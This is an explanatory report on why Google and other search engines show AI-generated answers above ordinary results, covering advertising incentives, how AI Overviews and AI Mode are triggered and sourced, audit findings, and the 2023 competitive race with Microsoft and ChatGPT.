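# Why search engines put AI-generated answers above the ordinary results: incentives and design choices

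## What are AI answers in search, and how did they reach the top of the page?

An AI answer is a passage that a language model writes in reply to a search query. A language model is a program that learns the patterns of language from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new sentences. Search engines usually place AI answers above the links to other websites on the results page. Google's version, AI Overviews, appears without the user asking for it. Google began testing the idea in 2023, made it standard in the United States in 2024, and now runs it in about 200 countries. Microsoft's Bing and other search engines also have AI answers, but there is far more evidence about Google's.

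Adverts and links filled the top of the results page for most of the history of web search. A company's reasons for giving that space to something else depend on how the page earns money.

### The results page and the bargain behind it

A results page consists mainly of organic results, which are unpaid links that the engine ranks by its estimate of their relevance. Sponsored results are adverts that look much like organic results but carry a small label, and they usually sit above or below the organic results. The page may also have special panels among the links, such as a weather forecast, a football score, a map of nearby restaurants or a row of products with prices.

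Only the sponsored results bring in money directly. Advertisers bid in an auction to appear for particular queries, and they usually pay only when somebody clicks. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), "Google Search and other" brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that ad clicks rose 8% that quarter and the price per click rose 4%. Together, these increases account for roughly all of the 12% rise in Google's search revenue.

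The organic results earn the search company nothing directly, but they are the reason people come. Publishers supply them, and a publisher here means anyone who runs a website that a search engine indexes, from a newspaper to Wikipedia. The engine uses a crawler, a program that visits websites and copies what it finds, to build an index that it can search in a fraction of a second. Publishers let the crawler in for free and expect visitors in return, so that they can show them adverts, sell them goods, or ask them to subscribe or donate. The search company gets free material that people want to find, and sells adverts next to it.

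Nobody signed the bargain between search engines and publishers, and it never promised publishers any particular number of visits. *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It* (Gonzales, 2026) describes the publisher's side as making something useful, winning a visible place in the results and then competing for the click. Google maintains that it still keeps its side, and in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* it called total organic clicks "relatively stable" from one year to the next. Publishers dispute this, and several studies have found fewer clicks on results pages that carry an AI answer.

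### Why some queries earn more than others

The reason for a search largely determines what the query is worth to the search engine. The usual classification of queries by purpose goes back to the computer scientist Andrei Broder, who proposed a version of it in 2002. People use informational queries to learn something, such as why leaves turn red or how long to boil an egg. They use navigational queries to reach a site they already have in mind, such as a bank's login page. They use commercial queries when they are thinking of buying, as in "walking boots size 8" or "cheap car insurance". Some classifications split commercial queries between people who are still comparing products and people who are ready to pay.

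Most advertising money comes from commercial queries because advertisers in the auction bid more for clicks that are likelier to lead to a sale. If a shop makes £40 profit on a pair of boots and one visitor in twenty buys a pair, each click is worth £2 to the shop on average, so it gains at any lower price. An insurer that keeps its customers for years can afford to pay much more. When several such firms compete for the same query, the price of a click climbs towards what it is worth to them. Few companies have anything to sell to a person wondering about red leaves, so few bid on that query and the engine may show no adverts at all. Navigational queries fall in between. The user has already chosen a destination, but companies sometimes buy adverts against their own names or a rival's.

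Searches with no purchase in mind are common. According to Think with Google, the company's site for marketers, only one in five searches made with Lens, Google's tool for searching with a picture, shows commercial intent.

Search engines and websites therefore have different things at stake. When a search engine explains red leaves on its own page, it gives up almost no advertising revenue, but a gardening website with the same explanation loses a visitor and the chance to show them adverts. On a query about car insurance, the engine can also lose revenue, because an answer at the top takes up space it could have sold to advertisers.

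### Fact panels and featured snippets

Google was answering questions on the results page long before it used language models to do so. In May 2012 it introduced the Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and the relations between them, and began showing panels of facts from it beside the results. A search for Marie Curie brought up a portrait, her dates of birth and death, and a list of relatives and prizes, so someone who wanted only a date no longer needed to open a biography. A search after which the user opens no external website is called a zero-click search.

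A panel of this kind can give only the facts in its database. Featured snippets, which Google added a couple of years later, drew on web pages instead. For a question such as how to remove a wine stain, the engine picked a passage from one of the pages it had ranked and displayed it in a box above the first organic result, with a link to the page. PPC Land, a trade publication that covers search advertising, notes that the text comes verbatim from a single page, so readers who doubt it can see at once who published it. Featured snippets also established a place above the links for written answers, and AI answers took over that place about ten years later.

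A language model now writes the text in that position. To produce an AI answer, the engine retrieves web pages and passes them to the model, a practice known as grounding, and the model writes a new passage that draws on several of them. If someone asks whether a heat pump costs less to run than a gas boiler, a featured snippet would quote the page the engine judged to answer the question best. An AI answer can combine an efficiency figure from one page with energy prices from a second and a warning about poorly insulated houses from a third, in sentences that appear on none of them. The links beside it lead to supporting pages, none of which is the source of the whole answer.

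Generated answers greatly widen the range of questions that a search engine can answer on its own page. A fact panel works only if the fact is in the database, and a featured snippet works only if one page contains the whole answer. A generated answer can combine parts from different sources. According to PPC Land, Google created AI Overviews because it concluded that no single page answers some questions well, and that a combined response would resolve them faster than a list of links.

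It also changes who is responsible for the words. In a preliminary ruling on 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for defamatory text in an AI Overview. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that a company whose system generates new text is the author of that text and no longer an intermediary. *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026), a study of more than 600 English-language articles about the feature from Australia's ADM+S Centre, which researches automated decision-making, makes a similar point about search in general. It describes the engine's role as gatekeeper as "increasingly generative, rather than indexical". A generative engine composes what people read as well as deciding which pages they are likely to see. In the articles, Google presented this as a saving of effort, journalists worried about misinformation and hidden sources, and search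 marketers worried about losing visibility. Ordinary users' views were largely missing.

### Google's products since 2023

Google announced its first AI-generated answers at its I/O developer conference in May 2023, three months after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing. It called the feature the Search Generative Experience and showed it only to people who signed up through Search Labs, its programme for experimental features. A year later, Google renamed the feature AI Overviews and turned it on by default for users in the United States, with no setting to turn it off.

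Google's other product, AI Mode, began separately as an experiment for paying subscribers. PPC Land gives dates for the spread of AI Overviews, and its *Google I/O 2026* (2026) gives dates for AI Mode up to 2025.

| Date | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Opt-in test as the Search Generative Experience | |
| May 2024 | Default-on in the United States | |
| August 2024 | Britain, India, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia | |
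| October 2024 | More than 100 countries | |
| March 2025 | Nine European countries | Experiment for subscribers to Google One AI Premium |
| May 2025 | 200 countries and 40 languages | All US users |
| October 2025 | | More than 40 further countries |
| January 2026 | Follow-up questions lead into AI Mode on mobile | |
| May 2026 | Follow-up questions lead into AI Mode on desktop too | |
| July 2026 | France | France |

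AI Overviews are blocks of generated text, with links, at or near the top of the standard results page, above the organic results. They appear only for some queries, and the engine's decision to show one is called triggering. Google currently describes the feature to users as a "quick snapshot" of a topic with links for further reading.

*Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes AI Mode as a separate tab in Google Search, next to those for images, videos and shopping, that replies in generated prose instead of ranked results. The user can ask follow-up questions in the same session, much as with a chatbot. Google says that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different text and links in each.

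During 2026 Google joined AI Overviews and AI Mode. In January, Google's *Just ask anything* announced that mobile users could ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. Google said that people in its tests preferred a search that flowed into a conversation. In May, Google extended this to desktop computers, as its *A new era for AI Search* sets out, and began to replace the search box. The box had been a single line for about 25 years. The new one expands to fit longer queries and accepts pictures, videos and files, according to GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026). Google said that people would still get a range of results. By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was telling investors that the company was merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search into one experience, as Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

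The link between AI Overviews and AI Mode makes them easy to confuse, and evidence about one often does not apply to the other. For example, studies of clicks on pages with an AI Overview cover pages where people can still scroll down to a list of ordinary links, which AI Mode does not have. Google tends to combine the two in its own statements. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that AI features in search were sending billions of clicks to websites every week, but the figure covered both products and he did not break it down or compare it with earlier years. In June 2025 Google began to count visits from AI Mode in Search Console, the tool that shows publishers how their pages perform in search, but it included them in the general web total, so site owners could not separate them. The dedicated reports that followed a year later count how often a page appears in the AI features,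 but not how often anyone clicks.

### How many people see them

Google's most recent user totals date from May 2026, when Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put AI Overviews at over 2.5 billion monthly active users, up from 1.5 billion in 2025, and AI Mode at over 1 billion. AI Mode had then been public for only a year, and Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S*, reports that its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Google repeated both user totals in a blog update on 31 August, according to the marketing firm Airefs (2026). On the October earnings call, Pichai reported the fastest growth in search queries for five years but gave no newer user total for either product.

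The two totals measure different behaviour. As Airefs points out, anyone whose search brings up a summary counts as an AI Overviews user, whether or not they wanted it or read it. The 2.5 billion therefore measures how widely Google shows the feature, and it would be large even if many people scrolled past. AI Mode's billion users are somewhat better evidence of demand, because reaching it takes some action, if only tapping a tab or asking a follow-up question. But that evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who tries AI Mode once in a month counts the same as a daily user, and since January typing a question beneath an AI Overview on a phone has been enough to bring someone there.

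## How is an AI answer made, and what decides whether one appears?

Google describes most of the process behind its AI answers in documents for website owners and the public. The most detailed is *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, published in November 2026, which Schwartz (2026) quotes at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google's documents contain no thresholds and no figures for how often an AI Overview appears.

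Two academic audits supply some of the missing measurements. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 Google queries in December 2025, nearly all on subjects that do not change with the news. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries, which are searches Google lists as suddenly popular, over 40 days in March and April 2026.

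### From query to answer

When somebody searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's guide for website owners, Google's search systems first have to interpret the query. According to Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), they can detect signs that a user is in a vulnerable situation, such as a risk of self-harm, or is looking for explicit content, though the lawn query raises neither concern.

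The engine also classifies queries by difficulty. In January 2026 Google began sending complex queries from paying subscribers to Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger language model, and kept faster models for simpler queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026). Google did not define "complex" in its announcement.

Triggering, the decision whether to show an AI answer, is the least documented step, and Google does not say when it happens. The engine could reject a query on its wording alone, before a model has written anything, or it could write an answer and then discard it. Google probably does both, since it refuses some topics outright, which needs no draft, and also checks finished responses before showing them.

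For an AI Overview, the engine starts with the ranked results for the query as the user typed it. It checks that they are relevant and passes short extracts from them to the model. The model may then write several related queries and run them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn, it might run separate searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to stop them from coming back. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search team, described the same procedure on a Google podcast, according to Search Engine Journal, saying that the system splits a complex query into parallel parts, retrieves results for each and merges them into one answer.

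Fan-out changes which websites have a chance of appearing. A page about preventing weeds might rank far down the results for the original query but near the top for one of the additional queries. Google says only that AI Overviews "may" use the technique, and it doesn't say how many searches a typical answer uses.

To be eligible for use in an AI answer, a page must be in Google's index, Google must be able to show it with a snippet, and its site must not have opted out of AI features, an option Google introduced in 2026. Google says site owners need no special files or markup. It is less clear which retrieval system supplies the pages in AI Mode. US antitrust filings describe a Google system named FastSearch, which is quicker than fully ranked search but returns poorer results. PPC Land notes that Google has not confirmed whether AI Mode uses it.

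The model then writes its answer from the retrieved material. Google uses a customised version of Gemini for this, together with its ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph. Google says part of AI Mode's training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs its developers want, in this case statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved sources support.

Google attaches links to pages that support what the model has written, a step it calls corroboration. Its models can find more supporting pages while composing an answer, so the links may extend well beyond the pages that ranked for the original query. Google says it balances relevance and quality against a clear layout and varied sources when it chooses links. Layout and variety don't depend on how much a page contributed to the text, so a page could inform an answer and receive no link. Google does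 not publish how much weight it gives each consideration.

Finally, the answer goes on the page. When Grossman and colleagues collected their data, users saw three sources and had to press a button or a link icon to see the others. Google also cuts off long answers, and users press "Show more" to read the rest. In January 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026), that button opened a layer over the results, which users had to close to get back to the ordinary links. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that by August some AI Overviews were expanding without a press, which pushed the ordinary results further down.

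### Google's test for showing an answer

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives the company's fullest account of when an AI Overview should appear. The overview should be able to add something to what people would already get from Search, and Google should have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google's example is a user who wants to understand information from a range of sources quickly. *AI features and your website*, Google's page for site owners, shortens the first condition to "additive to classic Search" and adds that AI Overviews often do not trigger. Google's advertising documentation, as PPC Land summarises it, describes the typical query as one with no single right answer.

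The lawn query easily qualifies for an AI answer, because the remedies differ and several pages together cover them better than one. A search for a bank's name should not qualify, since the user wants only the link.

AI Overviews appear more often than Google's wording suggests. One of Grossman and colleagues' query sets consists of questions such as "when was the first cell phone call made", which has one right answer that would fit in a fact panel. AI Overviews appeared for 86.2% of that set. They also appeared for 72.6% of Xu and colleagues' trending queries that began with "when". Either Google counts a little context around a date as an added benefit, or the condition excludes fewer queries than it seems to. Google has not defined "benefit", so outsiders cannot tell which.

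The second condition, confidence, accounts for most of the exclusions that Google has made public. Google tries to keep AI Overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous subjects and away from what it calls data voids. These are unusual or nonsensical queries for which the web has little reliable material, so a joke can easily be the best match. After embarrassing errors at the American launch in May 2024, Google limited the use of satire and added restrictions for queries where the feature was not proving helpful, according to 9to5Google.

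Google's position on news has become less clear. In its 2024 response to the launch errors, Google said it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news, where freshness and accuracy matter. In a March 2025 document, it said only that they "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories. It reissued the document in May 2025 without that sentence, and its current guide for website owners has no triggering rule. Dropping the sentence does not prove that the practice changed, and the audits still found few AI Overviews on trending topics. Grossman and colleagues found them on 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the previous five days and on 12.7% of older ones. This pattern fits a system that waits for reliable pages to accumulate.

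AI Mode applies a similar test, but the user has already chosen a generated answer. Google expects AI Mode to answer far more queries than AI Overviews do. When confidence is low, AI Mode generally shows a list of web results instead.

### What appears when there is no AI answer

Most pages without an AI Overview show the usual mixture of organic results, adverts and panels. But sometimes the engine starts to produce an answer and fails. Xu and colleagues programmed their software to recognise two messages that Google displays in place of an AI Overview, one saying that none is available for the search and the other that Google cannot generate one right now. They counted pages with either message as having no answer.

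Google also occasionally shows a featured snippet, the older format, when it cannot generate an AI Overview. Rajan Patel, a vice-president of engineering for Search, confirmed this in January 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Falls Back To Featured Snippets When AI Overviews Don't Generate* (2026). The snippet can look like an AI Overview, and Patel acknowledged that the presentation was not clear enough and asked for improvements. Until those arrive, readers may mistake a passage copied from one website for a summary of several.

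The fallback suggests that Google wants a written answer above the links for these queries, even if a model does not write it. Google has not said how often it uses the fallback, or whether it also shows a featured snippet when it decides that an AI Overview would add nothing.

### How often AI Overviews appear

Published estimates of how often an AI answer appears range from about one search in seven to nearly two in three, partly because each group chose to count different things. Grossman and colleagues think their most representative figure is the one for 5,000 real users' queries from a research collection published in 2020. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen measured the searches of US desktop users during a field experiment on clicks. SE Ranking's *Gemini 3 and a Google bug left 1 in 10 AI Overviews* gives the rate in a sample of keywords tracked by the company, which sells software to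 search marketers.

| Measured by | Queries | Device | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches by a US panel | Desktop | January to February 2026 | About 42% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 real users' queries | Simulated phone in New Jersey | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| SE Ranking | Marketing keywords | Not specified | December 2025 | 59.75% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending US queries | Desktop | March to April 2026 | 13.7% |
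| Xu and colleagues | The 4,198 of these phrased as questions | Desktop | March to April 2026 | 64.7% |

The wording of the query matters most. Xu and colleagues classed a query as a question if it began with a word such as "how", "who" or "is". The overall rate of AI Overviews was low because only 7.6% of the queries in their sample were questions, and AI Overviews appeared on 9.5% of the rest. If half the queries had been questions, with the rate for each type unchanged, the overall rate would have been about 37%. The subject matter lowered it further. Sport accounted for just over half of the queries, and AI Overviews appeared on fewer than one in ten of those, compared with 39.9% for science and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure.

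Even among questions, the first word made a large difference. AI Overviews appeared for 84.3% of trending queries beginning with "how" but only 39.8% of those beginning with "did". Longer queries also triggered them more often, whether or not they were questions. Among queries that were not questions, the rate was 3.4% for two-word queries and 38.7% for those with six or more words.

Grossman and colleagues isolated the effect of phrasing by rewriting some queries. For short product searches such as "star lamp projector galaxy", 17.4% of pages had an AI Overview. When they turned such searches into questions about which product to buy, the share rose to 92%. The low rate for plain product searches fits Google's test, since a row of products with prices already serves someone who knows what they want. These are also Google's most lucrative queries, so the low rate suits it commercially too,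 and trigger rates alone cannot distinguish between the two motives.

Phrasing also explains why two studies found such different rates of AI Overviews on political queries. They appeared on 7.5% of Xu and colleagues' trending political queries, but on 93.8% of the queries in which Grossman and colleagues asked what a named politician was known for.

Device had little effect on whether an answer appeared. When Grossman and colleagues repeated part of their collection on a simulated desktop computer in other locations, the rate for real users' queries was 52.2%, almost the same as on the phone. Device therefore doesn't explain the gap between their 51.5% and the panel's 42%. A likely cause is that a panel counts every search people make, including repeats, while a research collection usually lists each query once. This gives more weight in the panel to navigational searches, which are less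 likely than informational ones to trigger an AI Overview.

How often AI Overviews appear also depends on the date. SE Ranking found them on about 28% of its keywords in May 2025 and 60.85% in early January 2026, with the rate falling after Gemini 3 became the default model. According to PPC Land (2026), Google made that change worldwide on 27 January, in the middle of the panel's two months. Country can matter more than any other factor, as in France, where the rate was zero until July 2026.

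The panel's figure is the best guide to how often an ordinary person sees an AI answer, because it comes from real searches, in the proportions in which people made them. It applies to American desktop users in early 2026. The figures from the two audits are better for working out what triggers an AI Overview.

### Which websites the answers cite

Google says that AI Overviews present information "backed up by top web results", but both audits found that the links in an AI Overview differ considerably from the links below it.

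Grossman and colleagues compared the links in AI Overviews with the organic results on the same page using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of links two lists share by the number of distinct links in both together. It runs from 0 for no shared links to 1 for identical lists. The average was 0.18, roughly what two lists of ten links would score if they shared three. Low overlap is not unusual between search systems. On a ranking-based measure, Google's organic results had even less in common with Bing's than with Google's own AI Overviews. It is unusual, though, for both lists to come from one company's index and appear on one page.

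Xu and colleagues reported a closer match, with about 70% of the domains cited in an AI Overview also appearing somewhere on the first page of results. Much of the difference from the audit by Grossman and colleagues comes from the method. Xu and colleagues compared whole domains, so two different articles from the same newspaper counted as a match, and they checked them against every link on the first page, about 41 on average. Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages with about nine organic results. When Xu and colleagues looked only at the top five results, the overlap in domains fell to 25%.

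Fan-out would produce this pattern, because the additional searches bring in pages that do not rank for the original query. This is an inference, since neither audit could observe those searches. Yandex, the Russian search company, appears to work differently, writing its summaries from the top five organic results, according to Grossman and colleagues.

AI Overviews spread their citations across more sites than the ordinary results do. In Xu and colleagues' data, the ten most cited hosts received 29.7% of citations in AI Overviews, compared with 49.6% of the links on the first page. More than half of the hosts that AI Overviews cited appeared only once in 40 days. Grossman and colleagues likewise found that popular sites appeared less often in AI Overviews, especially as the first source. The top organic result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared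 with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview. Government and educational sites also appeared less often there.

Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube and google.com more often than the organic results did, and YouTube was the most cited host in Xu and colleagues' sample, with 5.5% of citations. This gives Google another incentive to show AI answers, since a click on a YouTube link keeps the visitor on a site Google owns. The audits do not show that Google set out to favour its own sites, and a video may be a good source for a "how to" query.

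The audits seem to disagree about the quality of cited sources. Xu and colleagues scored domains using expert and public ratings of news sources and found that those cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732 out of 1, against 0.645 for the first page. Grossman and colleagues found a move away from established institutions. Both findings can be true, because popularity differs from credibility and, for trending topics, 41.4% of first-page links led to social media platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, compared with 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews. The ratings also covered only about 60% of the sources that AI Overviews cited. Answers with better sources were not noticeably more faithful to those sources.

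Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews were less likely to cite websites that block Google-Extended, a control that lets publishers keep their pages out of training for future Gemini models. Google says the control has no effect on AI Overviews. The finding held after allowing for a site's popularity and subject category, but sites that block Google-Extended may differ in other ways, such as having a paywall, so blocking may not be the cause.

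Occasionally an answer has no sources. This was true of fewer than 1% of the AI Overviews that Grossman and colleagues collected in December 2025. After the change to Gemini 3, SE Ranking found that about one in ten had no sources, which it attributed partly to a bug. Every AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' spring sample had at least one source.

### How much the answers change between searches

Only Grossman and colleagues tested what happens when the same query goes to Google twice. They ran each of 100 queries twice at the same moment, with the same device and location. The sources in the two AI Overviews had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for the organic results. For lists of nine links, that is roughly the difference between sharing seven and sharing eight. Organic results also vary, and AI Overviews vary modestly more.

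AI Overviews vary more than organic results when the device or the wording of a search changes. Between a phone and a desktop computer, the similarity fell to 0.55 for AI Overviews and 0.69 for organic results, whereas switching between cities in New Jersey and Texas made almost no difference. The researchers also made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or removing a question mark. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list, these edits lowered the similarity from 0.69 to 0.49 for AI Overviews and from 0.86 to 0.74 for organic results. The researchers suggest that the lightweight model behind AI Overviews may depend more on the exact words than on what the user means.

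Across the edited queries, the more the two source lists differed, the more the wording of the two answers tended to differ, with a correlation of 0.62. The researchers compared words and did not check whether the facts had changed, so two answers could score as very different and still give the same advice about weeds. Even so, two people who ask the same thing in slightly different ways may read different summaries based on different websites.

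Xu and colleagues did not repeat their queries. Their closest evidence on change over time is the daily share of pages with an AI Overview, which stayed roughly level over the 40 days except for short rises around major events such as the Oscars and the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission. Individual answers could have changed a great deal even while that share held steady.

Over longer periods, Google changes both the model and the rankings. SE Ranking counted 14% fewer domains in AI Overviews after Gemini 3 arrived, although the ten most cited domains hardly changed. In November 2026, Google added a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to Search a couple of days after starting a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems. Schwartz objected to the timing because Google describes the AI features as directly integrated with ranking. A publisher whose citations fell that month would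 struggle to tell which change was responsible.

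## What competitive threat made search companies act?

Google had most of the technology for AI answers years before it put them on the results page. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by 2022 it had built a chatbot called LaMDA. It hurried to add AI answers to search only after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular.

### The launch race of 2022 and 2023

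In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answered questions in plain sentences instead of giving a list of links. The following month, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to a memo and an audio recording that the newspaper obtained, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved staff from research and other departments to AI products ahead of a conference in May. Pichai later said that he had not used the phrase "code red" but, according to Fortune (2023), did not deny that someone at Google had.

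Grant and Metz gave two reasons for Google's earlier reluctance. Chatbots mixed fiction with fact and could produce offensive text, which might damage the reputation of a trusted search engine. Chatbots also threatened advertising, which brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a start-up building similar technology, told the newspaper that people would not click on adverts if Google gave them "the perfect answer to each query".

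The two sides in the US government's antitrust case against Google later disagreed about why the company had delayed releasing its AI technology. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, reported that Google's executives attributed the delay to caution about a powerful technology. The Department of Justice argued that Google had been well ahead and held the technology back to protect its search monopoly. Either motive would have led Google to wait, so the delay alone does not show which one mattered.

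Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The next day Microsoft, which had recently agreed to invest billions more dollars in OpenAI, unveiled a version of Bing that ran on a new OpenAI model. *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (Irish Times, 2023) describes the launch version, which showed a summary in a box to the right of the links and added a chatbot that could plan a trip or compare products. Anyone with a desktop computer could try a limited number of queries before joining a waiting list.

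In the same article, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that the gross margin of search, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running it, would "drop forever". He said Microsoft would accept lower earnings from its own search business for the chance to take some of Google's. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) reports that he said of Google in another interview that week, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

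Google's first response, Bard, was a separate product that left the results page unchanged. The pressure grew that spring, when Google learned that Samsung was considering replacing it with Bing as the default search engine on Samsung phones. Google's contract for that position was worth a reported $3 billion a year. In May, Google staff warned in an internal presentation that chatbots were letting other providers reach users quickly, and that the company risked "ceding a new ecosystem" (Google, 2023). The same month, Google showed the Search Generative Experience, the forerunner of AI Overviews. Alphabet called it "an experiment", according to Fortune, and it stayed opt-in for a year, so most searches and adverts carried on as before.

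### The incumbent's dilemma

A dominant search company can lose money whether or not it answers questions on its own page. If it does, people may click on fewer adverts, a loss economists call cannibalisation because one of the company's products eats into the sales of another. If it doesn't, people may take their questions to a chatbot and not come back.

The table below sets out the choice. The figures are invented, with Google's yearly profit from search before chatbots set at 100.

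| | Chatbots turn out to be a weak substitute for search | Chatbots turn out to be a strong substitute for search |
|---|---|---|
| Google adds AI answers | 95: it loses some ad clicks and pays for the computing, with little to show for it | 85: it bears the same costs but keeps most of its users |
| Google leaves the page alone | 100: nothing changes | 60: many users leave and take valuable queries with them |

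Adding answers costs Google 5 if chatbots prove to be weak substitutes for search and saves it 25 if they prove to be strong ones. With these figures, adding answers is the better bet if Google thinks the chance of a strong substitute is above one in six, or 5 / (5 + 25). A company can therefore rationally damage its own business to guard against a threat it considers unlikely.

The result depends on the cost of the answers. If they cost 20 instead of 5, the top row becomes 80 and 70, and Google should add them only if it thinks the chance of a strong substitute is above two in three. Before ChatGPT, nobody had shown that the public would use a chatbot instead of a search engine, so leaving the page alone was the profitable choice. That fits the Justice Department's account of the delay and the cautious account equally well.

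Self-cannibalisation also makes sense only if AI answers keep users who would otherwise leave. If users prefer ChatGPT because they want a long conversation or help with an essay, a paragraph above the links will not keep them, and Google will lose them while still paying for the answers. The users at risk of leaving must be worth keeping too, which depends on the kinds of queries they would take elsewhere.

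On this last point the evidence from the antitrust case is mixed. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Amit Mehta found that chatbots had not so far taken commercial queries from search engines. People used them mostly for other things, including informational queries, which earn Google little. Google loses almost no revenue on the day someone asks ChatGPT about red leaves, but a person who gets used to doing that may later ask it about walking boots. Pichai testified that there was nothing "fundamentally different" between commercial and non-commercial queries, and pointed to ChatGPT's new shopping feature. Still, Google was in a better position in 2023 than the simple dilemma suggests, because it could begin with the queries that carried the fewest adverts.

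Some internal Google documents that became exhibits in the case show executives reasoning this way. Notes by Google staff from October 2024 record a discussion of the Gemini app, the successor to Bard. Nick Fox, a senior executive, set out three possible outcomes: search traffic holds up, Google loses some of it to Gemini, or Google loses it to ChatGPT. He preferred the first but considered the third the worst, so he argued for supporting Gemini. The notes concern the app, not AI Overviews, but both involve a choice between losing search traffic to Google's own product and losing it to a competitor's.

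Google loses much less money when people move from Search to another of its products if that product carries adverts. The Gemini app had none at the time of the hearing, and another executive at the October meeting wanted to introduce them as soon as possible. AI Overviews appear on a page that already carries adverts, so Google can answer the question and still earn money from the visit. When Google planned in July 2024 to bring the conversational Gemini into Search, its list of principles included "Preserve ads revenue". The first principle was to make a product that people would find valuable and enjoy using.

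### Why Microsoft had less to lose

Microsoft faced the same technology with a far smaller search business to protect. In February 2023 Bing had about 3% of the world's searches and Google 93%, according to Statcounter figures reported in the Irish Times. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the contest "asymmetric" because Google had to defend all its search profits, while any gain was extra for Microsoft. "All I need is a few more users," he said in an interview quoted in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*.

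Microsoft told investors on its *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023) that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Its search business had earned $11 billion the year before. If AI answers cut its advertising revenue per search by a tenth, Microsoft would lose $1.1 billion, which it could make up by gaining about 0.6 of a point of the market. A company with 93% of searches would need about ten more points to make up the same proportional loss, but only seven were left.

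The cost of computing was just as lopsided. A Morgan Stanley analyst noted on the call that OpenAI had spoken of a couple of cents per query, and that people ran about 10 billion searches a day. At two cents each, and using Statcounter's market shares, answering every query would have cost Microsoft about $2 billion a year and Google about $68 billion. The real costs were lower, since Google has never shown an AI answer for every query and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the cost to fall with scale. But the difference helps explain why Microsoft was willing to offer an expensive feature. Hood told the analysts that each new user would add to gross profit even at the higher cost.

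Microsoft also expected to show fewer adverts per user. Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for its search business, said each advert would be worth more to advertisers because Bing would have more information about what the person was trying to do.

The new Bing had a promising start. Nadella said in April 2023 that it had more than 100 million daily active users, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Points to a 'Generational Shift' In Web Search Triggered By OpenAI* (2023). By July people had held over a billion sessions with its chatbot, and Search Engine Journal (2023) reported that its search volumes were still growing. These totals don't measure market share, and Bing could grow while remaining tiny compared with Google. When Nadella testified in the antitrust case that October, Oreskovic (2023) described Bing as "still a bit player". The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped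 Bing chat for search* (2023) reported that before the end of the year Nadella was calling his February challenge "exuberance".

Bing's position did not improve much afterward, either. Mehta wrote in September 2025 that, to the court's knowledge, Bing's product development had not increased its market share, even though Microsoft believed it had closed the quality gap on desktop computers. No new distributor had made Bing its default, and Neeva, a start-up with an AI-based search engine, had left the market.

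The court attributed this to distribution. Half of all US searches went through defaults covered by Google's contracts, such as the search box in Apple's Safari browser, and another fifth came from people who had installed Google's Chrome browser themselves. Most people keep the search engine their phone or browser gives them, so they never saw improvements to Bing's results page. ChatGPT didn't need those defaults because people went directly to its website or app.

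Competition from Bing probably does not explain why Google made AI Overviews standard in May 2024, because that challenge had faded by then, as Nadella had said. In the October 2024 notes, the rival that worried Google's executives was ChatGPT.

### What the antitrust case revealed about chatbots

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, mainly by paying phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies to make its search engine the default. He heard evidence on what to do about it in April and May 2025. The first witness at that hearing described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, which no witness had done at the earlier trial.

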